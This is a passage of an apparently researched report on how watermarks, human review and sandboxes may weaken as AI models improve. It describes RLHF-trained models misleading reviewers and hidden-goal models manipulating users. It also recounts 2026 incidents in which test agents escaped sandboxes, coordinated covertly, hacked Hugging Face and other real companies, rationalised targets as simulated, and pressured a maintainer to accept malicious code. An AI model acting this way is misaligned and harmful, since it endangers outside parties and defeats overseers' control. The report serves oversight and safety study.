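OpenAI, one of those partners, announced in May 2026 that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface would carry SynthID. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company combines the mark with a signed provenance record because the record contains more information but is easily lost, for example in a screenshot. Under the European Code of Practice, images should generally carry both. If OpenAI's public checking tool finds neither,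 it gives no firm result about the image's origin.

Google opened its SynthID detector to users worldwide in October 2026 and plans to cover Apple's models "soon", as Romero reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (2026). The hidden watermark also matters more now that Google lets users remove the visible one, according to Bonk's *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* (2026).

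Independent tests of SynthID are still small. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) examined 200 images that people had made with an OpenAI model and shared on X, and found SynthID in 36. The number is low mostly because OpenAI was still introducing the mark, and the first marked images appeared on 25 April. The test can't show how many marks were lost in sharing. None of 200 real photographs triggered the detector, though a sample that size can't rule out a false positive rate of around 1%.

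Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found apparent false alarms. Google's detector labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, but the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Five cases aren't enough to estimate a false positive rate, but even a rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms for every million unmarked images checked.

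*MarkNull* (2026) reports that SynthID withstood one type of removal attack but failed against stronger ones. The researchers used only 20 images from a Google model and checked the results through Gemini. This sample is enough to show that removal is possible, but far too small to estimate how often it would succeed.

When several companies use the same watermark, images are easier to check, but one successful attack could affect all of their generators. Google can update the detector, but it can't change the watermark in images that people have already downloaded, so a watermark added in 2026 may have to withstand the models of 2030.

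### The missing comparison between models

None of these studies compares successive generations of image models. Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues used the same open diffusion model from 2022. The later attacks are more effective against some watermarks, but they used different methods and were tested on different images and watermarks, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from better denoising.

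A fair comparison would apply the same amount of noise to the same marked images and vary only the model that reconstructs them. If the noise is strong enough, the theorem predicts low detection rates for every model. Model generations should then differ mainly in how good the images look and how closely they match the originals. As with paraphrasing, detection rates alone would not show this improvement.

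With less noise, some of the mark would remain, and the effect of a better model is harder to predict. It might remove the mark more reliably because it represents natural images more accurately, or it might preserve more fine detail, including some of the mark. The available evidence supports the claim that denoising weakens faint watermarks, but it doesn't show how quickly the protection declines as image models improve.

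## Human overseers and persuasion

When a model does work with consequences, such as changing a company's software, developers often require a person to approve the work before it takes effect. Human approval also shapes models during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to give answers that the second model rates highly.

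Approval protects people only if reviewers are more likely to accept good work than bad. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 10 of them faulty, and a reviewer accepts 20% of the faulty ones, so 2 get through. A better model might write only 5 faulty programs but make them look so sound that the reviewer accepts 60% of them. Then 3 get through, even though the model wrote half as many faulty programs. Human review becomes a weaker safeguard if models improve faster at making work look correct than at doing it correctly.

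In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute concluded that oversight methods largely work well on today's models but depend on conditions that are likely to weaken.

### Opinions, debates and approvals

Most persuasion experiments measure whether people change an opinion, usually about politics. The questions seldom have a correct answer, so changing one's mind is not necessarily a mistake. Debate experiments measure which of two opposing sides convinces a judge, or whether one debater persuades the other. In approval experiments, people review work that researchers already know to be right or wrong, and the researchers count how often the reviewers accept the wrong work.

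Only the experiments on approval test the safeguard directly, but the largest experiments have been about political opinions. The political experiments show how persuasive models are and what makes them more persuasive, which matters for oversight if the same skill also works on reviewers.

### Bigger models and single messages

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. The researchers used 24 models to write messages of 150 to 250 words on ten US policy issues. Each of 25,982 American adults read one message from a model or a human researcher, or no message, and then rated their agreement with a policy. The researchers gave the open models the same extra training so that they would differ mainly in size.

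A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 percentage points. The effect grew with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training, by an estimated 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in size. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters would increase persuasion as much as going from 100 billion to 1,000 billion, which adds 100 times as many parameters. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the leading models in the test, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model significantly outperformed the human writers.

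The forecast for much larger models depends heavily on which curve the researchers choose. Over the sizes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, a curve that levels off fitted the data only slightly better than a logarithmic one. But if a model grew from 300 billion to 30 trillion parameters, the levelling curve predicts a gain of 1.25 points, while the logarithmic curve predicts about 5.8.

They also suggest why the effect might level off. The smallest models often failed to write a legible message that stayed on topic and argued for the right side. The leading models already did this perfectly, so they had no room to improve at it. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, and it applies to short messages, which can't respond to a reader's objections.

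### What mattered more than size

In a larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more so. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

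The study compared several ways to make a model more persuasive. The effects below are in percentage points of agreement with the model's side.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| Later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Optimising open models for persuasion | 2.3 |
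| Optimising companies' own models for persuasion | 0.6 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed only in OpenAI's later training. Their persuasiveness differed by slightly more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers found no reliable effect of size among models that companies had trained in their own ways. A forecaster who knew only the size of next year's models could therefore be badly wrong about how persuasive they would be.

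The attacker may not need a leading model either. After optimisation, an open model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, was at least as persuasive as the earlier version of GPT-4o. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) also found that targeted training made a small open model more persuasive. In their experiment with 835 people, GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did.

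### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model to check 466,769 factual claims made by the persuasive models in the conversation study, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the later version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Overall, its claims were 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the earlier version's.

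False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not persuade people significantly more. The number of claims a model made mattered, whether they were true or false. This suggests that a fact-checker could remove every false claim and still leave much of the persuasive effect, since a model can mislead people by selecting some true facts and leaving others out.

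The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. In these conditions, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation. In a nine-minute conversation, a listener would have about 25 seconds to check each claim.

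### Results from newer models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. They counted how many people supported a policy, so their figures aren't comparable with those from the agreement scales above. In the August experiment, conversations with a model raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay lower in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advert. Conversations against a higher minimum wage had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advert, although the researchers adapted the advert figure from an earlier study.

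That earlier study had found no significant difference in persuasiveness between an older Claude model and humans. But the adverts lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns. A campaign could use the comparison to judge what it might gain by replacing adverts with chatbots, though it doesn't establish that models argue better than people who have the same amount of time.

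The two experiments had different designs, so it is harder to judge whether newer models are more persuasive than their predecessors. But both included Grok 4, which can serve as a rough baseline. The table shows how many points more persuasive each company's models were than Grok 4 on the minimum wage.

| Company | Model in August | Lead over Grok 4 | Model in November | Lead over Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
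| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.4 | Gemini 3 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | −1.0 | GPT-5 | 3.8 |

Each newer model has a bigger lead than its predecessor, but the increases have margins of error of up to about five points. Also, the August models argued only against a higher minimum wage, while the November models argued against whatever each participant believed. The results are therefore consistent with Chen and colleagues' conclusion that gains in general ability are making models substantially more persuasive, but they don't prove it. Grok 4's reported score on a hard exam of expert knowledge was about twice that of an OpenAI model released three months earlier, yet Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models in November.

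Their results also cast doubt on the persuasive value of facts and evidence. The instruction that had worked best in the British study raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but reduced GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. A technique that makes one model more persuasive can evidently make another less so, which is another obstacle to forecasting.

### Debating with a model

In Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), 900 people had short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued for a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers measured how much each person agreed with the opponent's side before and after the debate,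 and did not use a judge.

People who faced GPT-4 with access to their personal information had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more strongly with their opponent than people who faced a human without it (confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). The researchers also express this as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This means that if we compared one person from each group, ignoring ties, the person who faced GPT-4 would be the more persuaded in 64.4% of comparisons, because odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 1.812/2.812. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed 64.4% of people's minds.

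The average difference between the two groups was a modest 0.36 points on a five-point scale. In every other condition, including GPT-4 without personal information, people tended to move further towards the side they had been assigned. Arguing for a position may have strengthened their belief in it.

The original article also stated that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) after finding a calculation error. The estimated advantage is 48.7%, but the confidence interval includes zero (−2.9% to 127.6%, p = 0.07). The study therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal information outperformed human debaters, but not that the personal information was the reason.

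Other studies suggest that personalisation makes little difference to persuasion. It added only 0.4 points in the British conversations. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4 messages tailored to the reader and generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result, and found that interactive messages weren't clearly more persuasive than generic ones either. If reviewers respond in the same way, hiding their identities from the model would not protect them much.

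Opinion change also doesn't measure whether the better debater is right. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* (2026), three models examined pictures of crops and discussed their diagnoses. Grok-4.20 was among the less accurate, and it changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases. But Qwen-VL, another of the models, cited Grok's reasoning 324 times as its reason for changing a verdict. The models were persuading each other, so the result doesn't show how people would respond, but it does show that a debate can reward confidence over accuracy.

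### When people approve wrong work

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training a model to win approval makes people more likely to accept its mistakes. They compared small models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the first, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

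Thirty-five people with experience of this kind of reading had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The researchers already knew which answers were right from careful readers who had no time limit, and which programs were right from a much larger set of tests.

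| Task and what the training rewarded | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, predicted ratings of chatbot answers in general | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the models were trained, people accepted about 24 more of every 100 wrong answers to the reading questions. The training barely changed how often the models were right, but it raised overall approval by 6 to 14 percentage points. On one version of the reading task, people's judgments were wrong 42.9% of the time before training and 58.5% afterwards, which is worse than random guessing.

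The reviewers stayed careful. They used the full three minutes for answers from both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one. The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it selective and some invented. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the few tests reviewers had time to write.

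No one told the models to mislead people. Rewarding answers for looking correct weakened human approval as a safeguard without making the models better at the task. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded answers for being correct, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often.

For programming, the models were trained on a stand-in for human approval instead of real approvals. The researchers had noticed that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed two such tests. This measure correlated with people's judgments (0.59) almost as closely as those judgments correlated with one another (0.63). The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now several generations old. Because the study didn't compare weaker and stronger models, it can't show whether wrong work becomes more convincing as models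 become more capable.

### Would trained reviewers do better?

A professional reviewer should be harder to persuade than someone discussing the minimum wage online, for several reasons. Political questions depend partly on values, whereas whether a program corrupts the customer database is a question of fact. Participants in the opinion studies had little reason to look anything up, but a reviewer can read the records of what the model did, run the program, ask a colleague and refuse to approve anything until the doubts are settled. Most importantly, the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the model's own account of its work.

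Political persuasion also had to last to matter, and in the British study more than half of the effect had faded within a month. But a reviewer's approval can take effect immediately, so doubts the next morning may come too late if the program has already deleted the data.

Tools reduce the problem only if reviewers have time to use them well. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code, yet they accepted nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs. With more than ten minutes per program, they would presumably have written more tests and found more faults. But in eight hours a reviewer can check 48 programs at ten minutes each, or only 8 at an hour each. If models produce work faster than an organisation adds reviewers, the organisation must either delay the work or check each piece less carefully.

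Long experience could also make reviewers more sceptical, or faster and more willing to trust a model that has usually been right. These experiments don't settle which effect is stronger, since none of them tested full-time reviewers who had hours to spend on each case. The opinion studies are weak evidence about such reviewers for the same reason. They are more relevant to a manager who reads a model's summary and clicks "approve", because that decision depends on how persuasive the summary is.

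Organisations can choose how much their reviewers rely on the model's explanation. If reviewers must run independent tests before they read it, their approval depends more on the tests and less on the model's skill with words. For decisions that can't be tested, such as whether a business plan is wise, the explanation may be most of the information a reviewer has.

### A second model as adviser

Another option is to help the person during the conversation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a second model that reads a conversation and privately warns the person if it detects manipulation. The warden doesn't see the other model's private reasoning, and it can't block anything, so the person still makes the decision.

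The researchers recruited 120 people online, and each of them made four decisions with a model's help:

- which of two candidates to hire
- which files a coding assistant may access
- which business strategy to present to a board
- which of three funds to invest in

In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate or to give the assistant access to their whole home directory. In the other two, it simply tried to help. Half of the design included a warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the Gemini 3 Flash it was watching.

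Without a warden, people made the decision the attacking model was steering them toward 65.4% of the time. With one, they did so 30.4% of the time. The rate fell by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board pitch. The 19-point fall for hiring was not statistically significant. Some people would probably have chosen the weaker candidate or the worse fund without any manipulation, so not all of the 65.4% reflects persuasion.

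The warden also made people more suspicious of honest advice. It reduced the success rate of helpful models by 8.6 percentage points because it sometimes flagged an ordinary discussion of a candidate's strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. Whether this is acceptable depends on how common manipulation is. If 10 of every 100 conversations were manipulative, the warden would prevent about 3.5 bad decisions but spoil about 7.7 good ones. The two numbers would be equal if about one in five conversations were manipulative.

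This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is often wrong. Refusing a safe request for files may delay the user by a few minutes, while opening a home directory to an attacker could expose years of private data. When the warden made people wary of file access, they usually offered a narrower option, such as uploading a single file. A warden therefore makes the most sense for decisions where a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong refusal.

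Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which a model took the person's place. Wardens from the same company as the attacker reduced its success rate as follows.

| Warden | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak, comparable to the model it protects | 13.5% |
| Medium | 12.8% |
| Strong, comparable to the attacker | 10.8% |

Even the weak wardens provided most of the protection, perhaps because spotting a suspicious argument is easier than inventing one. But the simulated targets behaved differently from people, and wardens hurt honest advisers more here, with a loss of 14.8 percentage points. Simply telling the target to be sceptical worked better than some wardens, though not as well as the best. The researchers did not try that with people, so part of the benefit in the human study may have come from participants being on guard rather than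 the warden's advice.

The table doesn't show how long a warden would remain useful, because it uses the same attackers throughout. Attempts to fit scaling laws to model overseers do vary the attacker, but on other tasks. A warden also has to be able to recognise manipulation. If a future model could mislead people with arguments that look entirely ordinary, the weak warden might find nothing to report.

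### Can persuasion serve honest explanation?

The skill that helps a model defend a mistake can also help it explain a correct answer. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) cites studies in which models talked people out of conspiracy theories and made them more willing to be vaccinated. The paper also distinguishes a model's ability to persuade from its willingness to try. A developer may be able to reduce that willingness without making the model worse at explaining things. Clear explanations matter because a reviewer who rejects a sound repair to a power station's software over a confusing explanation has made a serious mistake too.

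Experiments on explanations give this reply only limited support. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports on 320 people who were asked to predict whether students would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The explanations always supported GPT-4o's actual prediction, so the study didn't test deliberate deception.

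People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but they weren't more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the extra trust went to wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations did not reliably increase trust, and people took longer to decide after reading them. About 31% of those who saw neutral explanations did better than GPT-4o, compared with about 23% of those who saw either kind of persuasive explanation, though this difference could be due to chance.

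A safeguard can also get weaker while average accuracy rises. Suppose a reviewer checks 90 sound programs and 10 faulty ones, and accepts 72 of the sound ones and 3 of the faulty ones, making 79 correct decisions. With persuasive explanations, the reviewer accepts 81 sound programs and 6 faulty ones, making 85 correct decisions. The reviewer is now more accurate overall but accepts twice as many faulty programs.

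The case for persuasive criticism is stronger than the case for persuasive explanation. An explanation written by the model that did the work usually pushes the reviewer towards approval, whether or not the work is right. A critic, like the warden, pushes towards rejection, so its mistakes mainly cause delays and unnecessary refusals. Wen and colleagues list criticism, debate and help with writing tests among the ways models could assist human reviewers, but note that most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

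A critic is most useful when it points to something the reviewer can check. If it reports that a program fails when a customer's name contains an apostrophe, the reviewer can run the program with such a name, and the result won't depend on how persuasive the critic's argument was.

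## Sandboxes and coding skill

No reviewer can check every action of a model that works by itself for hours, so developers also limit what those actions can reach. They run the model's programs in a sandbox, which is meant to isolate them from all other systems. A model can't get out through persuasion, because a sandbox doesn't work by judging whether an action is wise. But a sandbox is mostly software, and leading models have become very good at finding faults in software.

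In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that models had gone beyond the limits of security tests and acted against real systems. Some exploited a previously unknown flaw, and others used an internet connection that should have been closed. In the institute's tests, the models had permission to use the internet but no clear limits on what they could do there.

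### What a sandbox is made of

An agent is a model that does a task through a series of actions, such as running a program, reading the result and choosing the next step. The model usually runs on one set of computers, and its actions run on another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out these actions.

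The lightest kind of sandbox is a container. It gives a program its own view of the files and hides the other programs on the machine, but all the containers on a machine share the core of one operating system. A flaw in that core can let a program out. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including the operating system. A program that takes over the virtual machine's operating system still has to find a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine, which is usually harder because that software does fewer things. Virtual machines start more slowly and use more memory, so developers who need thousands of sandboxes often prefer containers. They can also run a container inside a virtual machine, so that an attacker has to break out twice.

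Containers and virtual machines separate a program from the rest of the computer it runs on. Network rules determine which other computers it can contact, and permissions determine what it may do with the files and accounts it can reach.

Any of these parts can contain a flaw, a mistake in the software that lets a program do something the designers never intended. People can also misconfigure software that works properly. If an engineer means to block every outside connection but leaves one open, the software will allow that connection, as configured. The software's maker can fix a flaw with an update, but an update won't correct a setting that the maker doesn't know is wrong.

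Few sandboxes are completely closed. The model has to send commands in and get results out, and many tasks require software from outside the sandbox. Each opening gives the model something else to interact with, and the software that handles the opening may have flaws.

### How small chances of error add up

Suppose a sandbox has 20 settings that all have to be right, and each one independently has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With 100 settings, it would be about 63%. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% per setting would reduce the chance of an error in 20 settings to about 2%.

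Real errors often aren't independent. If engineers copy one template into a thousand sandboxes, a mistake in the template affects all of them. The engineers can fix it in one place, but until someone notices the mistake, every test that uses the template is exposed.

An error does no harm until a program exploits it. If the sandbox has an 18% chance of containing an error, and a weak model would find that error 5% of the time, the chance of an escape is about 0.9%. For a stronger model that would find it 90% of the time, the chance is about 16%. Escapes would become 18 times as common, even though the engineers were no more careless. Repetition also matters, because a model that notices an error in one run out of 1,000 will notice it about ten times in 10,000.

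The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that leading models could often escape containers with common configuration errors. Larger models and bigger computing budgets raised the success rate, but no model solved the hardest cases.

### An unknown flaw in a tested sandbox

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software weaknesses, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability.

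The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but it could contact one internal service that the tasks needed. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories.

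There is good reason to think the models' skill defeated this barrier. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the models combined several flaws that nobody had known about. In early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected service and removed the weaknesses it knew of. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet because the models could find other weaknesses.

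The agents were also more capable together than OpenAI had planned for. The company had set up most of them to work alone, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, shared their discoveries and divided up the work. A sandbox that would contain any one of them could therefore fail to contain the group.

There is also much evidence of human error. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent use the improvised message board and other agents reach the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand how significant this was. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company later found that the current version of this software would have alerted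 the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

In a later step that resembled the patch gap, on 19 July, the agents used a recently published flaw to take control of a machine that their own test environment ran on. Using a published flaw takes less skill than finding an unknown one, and faster patching might have prevented this step.

OpenAI had also given the models tasks that may have had no solution. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved correctly by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. Training probably contributed too, because one training run sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment to get around broken or missing tools. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI called the incident as much a failure of alignment (the model's willingness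 to stay within its task) as of security.

The models got out of the sandbox through skill, but they stayed out for so long largely because of human decisions. A quicker response in June might well have protected Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have made the sandbox secure.

A smaller escape allows a rough comparison between older and newer models. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes how one of OpenAI's internal models spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post its work publicly, despite an instruction to post it only on an internal channel. OpenAI noted that the weakness was not new, and that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. The case meets the requirement for a test of erosion because the barrier stayed the same while the models changed. But it is a single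 anecdote, and the earlier models may have lacked persistence more than skill.

### A connection that should have been closed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and describes three incidents, which involved six runs. All three incidents took place in an environment built by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. The models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information, an exercise known as capture the flag. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that a configuration error had left machines in the exercise connected to the internet.

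Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate includes many runs that may have given the model no opening or no reason to look for one. The chance that a model attacks a real system when it finds an open connection should be estimated only from runs in which the connection was open and the model had failed to reach its intended target. There were probably far fewer of those.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen login details to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into a company's application. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations before it published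 its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

These incidents are mostly evidence of human error. The models didn't need to find a flaw to reach the internet, and once there they used only basic techniques. Anthropic objects to describing this as an escape, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction to that effect. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Aviv Nahum, head of Above Security, calls incidents like these "preventable security mistakes".

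The internet access may have been deliberate, though. A source told Axios that it was meant to make the tests more realistic, and that the companies hadn't fully agreed on how such tests should run (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*). If so, the mistake would have been in the agreement between the companies, and a technician could have checked every setting against Irregular's own plan without finding it.

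The same environment also failed for another customer, which shows that developers who rely on one supplier can share its errors. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models reached the internet from a test supplied by Irregular and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

Skill still mattered even with the connection open. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and a model that lost track of its task after 20 minutes would be unlikely to have reached someone else's database. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its intended target before it turned to the real company. An open connection was probably a minor fault when models couldn't do much with it.

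### What the models did when the targets looked real

In its first account, published on 30 July, Anthropic reported that the three models had reacted differently to signs that they were attacking real systems. In September, it published a much longer assessment, for which its researchers had replayed parts of the incidents many times, sometimes after editing the evidence the model saw.

| Model | Reaction in the incident | What the replays showed |
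|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that the company was real, but continued in all four runs | More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the rate of action against it from 69% to 23%. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated | More evidence changed what the model said but not what it did, until a message stated outright that the system was real. |
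| Internal research model | Stopped after it recognised a real company | It stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. |

In July, Anthropic had said the research model's decision to stop was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. Given the 5.5% figure, the decision may have been mostly luck, although a model with a low chance of stopping at any one point could still be likely to stop eventually. If each block of ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the decisions were closely linked, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

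Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* pointed out at the time that Anthropic's own research had found such written reasoning unreliable. In its September assessment, Anthropic conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, which favours conclusions that let the task continue, and partly to recklessness.

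The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described its evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. It evidently could recognise real systems but rarely used that ability once it had committed to a plan. A reminder of which systems were part of the exercise stopped it 90% of the time if it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three turns since the reminder.

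Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, whose records its first search had missed. This brought the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had also misconfigured it. The model tried to give up seven more times before the session ended, and in the meantime it attacked an outside party's systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company found no other case of similar severity.

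Whether a model attacks a real system therefore depends on its willingness as well as its skill, and more skilled models aren't necessarily more willing. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls could make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test.

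A sandbox is meant to contain a model that behaves badly, so better behaviour is no substitute for one. Better behaviour also makes the number of escapes a poor measure of sandbox strength. A company could go a year without an escape because its sandboxes were sound, or because its models had the skill to get out but didn't try.

### Permission without clear limits

The UK AI Security Institute's tests failed for another reason. The institute deliberately gave agents live internet access so they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. In its instructions, it listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but it didn't explain how they could use the rest of the internet.

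In tests that began on 25 July, the institute identified 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly developed program and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

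The institute had opened the connection on purpose, so the models didn't have to defeat a barrier. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the actions, so one could call this human error. But most people with permission to download tools would not conclude that they could deceive a stranger into accepting malicious code. The models were skilled enough to carry out a plan that the institute hadn't thought to prohibit, and a longer list of prohibitions would probably have left out something else. The institute is now building network controls that restrict when agents can go online, and monitoring that can block an action before it reaches an outside system.

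### What the cluster of incidents can show

IST asks whether so many incidents at two leading companies mean that models have crossed a common threshold of ability. It also notes that in every incident, developers or testers had switched off some safeguards, nobody was monitoring the models in real time, and the models had some way to reach the internet.

The disclosures came within a few weeks because OpenAI's announcement led others to look, so their timing is weaker evidence of a threshold than it appears. Anthropic's incidents went back to January, and it found the earliest one last. Meta has since reported an incident in its own testing, according to Axios, while METR (2026) found no sign of agents hacking outsiders in an initial scan of its tests. Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many tests each organisation ran, how well it sealed them and how thoroughly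 it searched for incidents.

The evidence suggests that sandboxes weaken as models get better at coding. A sandbox that OpenAI had checked failed against a model with strong coding skill, and previously harmless errors became dangerous. To measure how fast sandboxes weaken, researchers would need to run successive models in identical sandboxes, with the same task, instructions and computing budget, and count escape attempts separately from successful escapes.

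### Using the same skill for repairs

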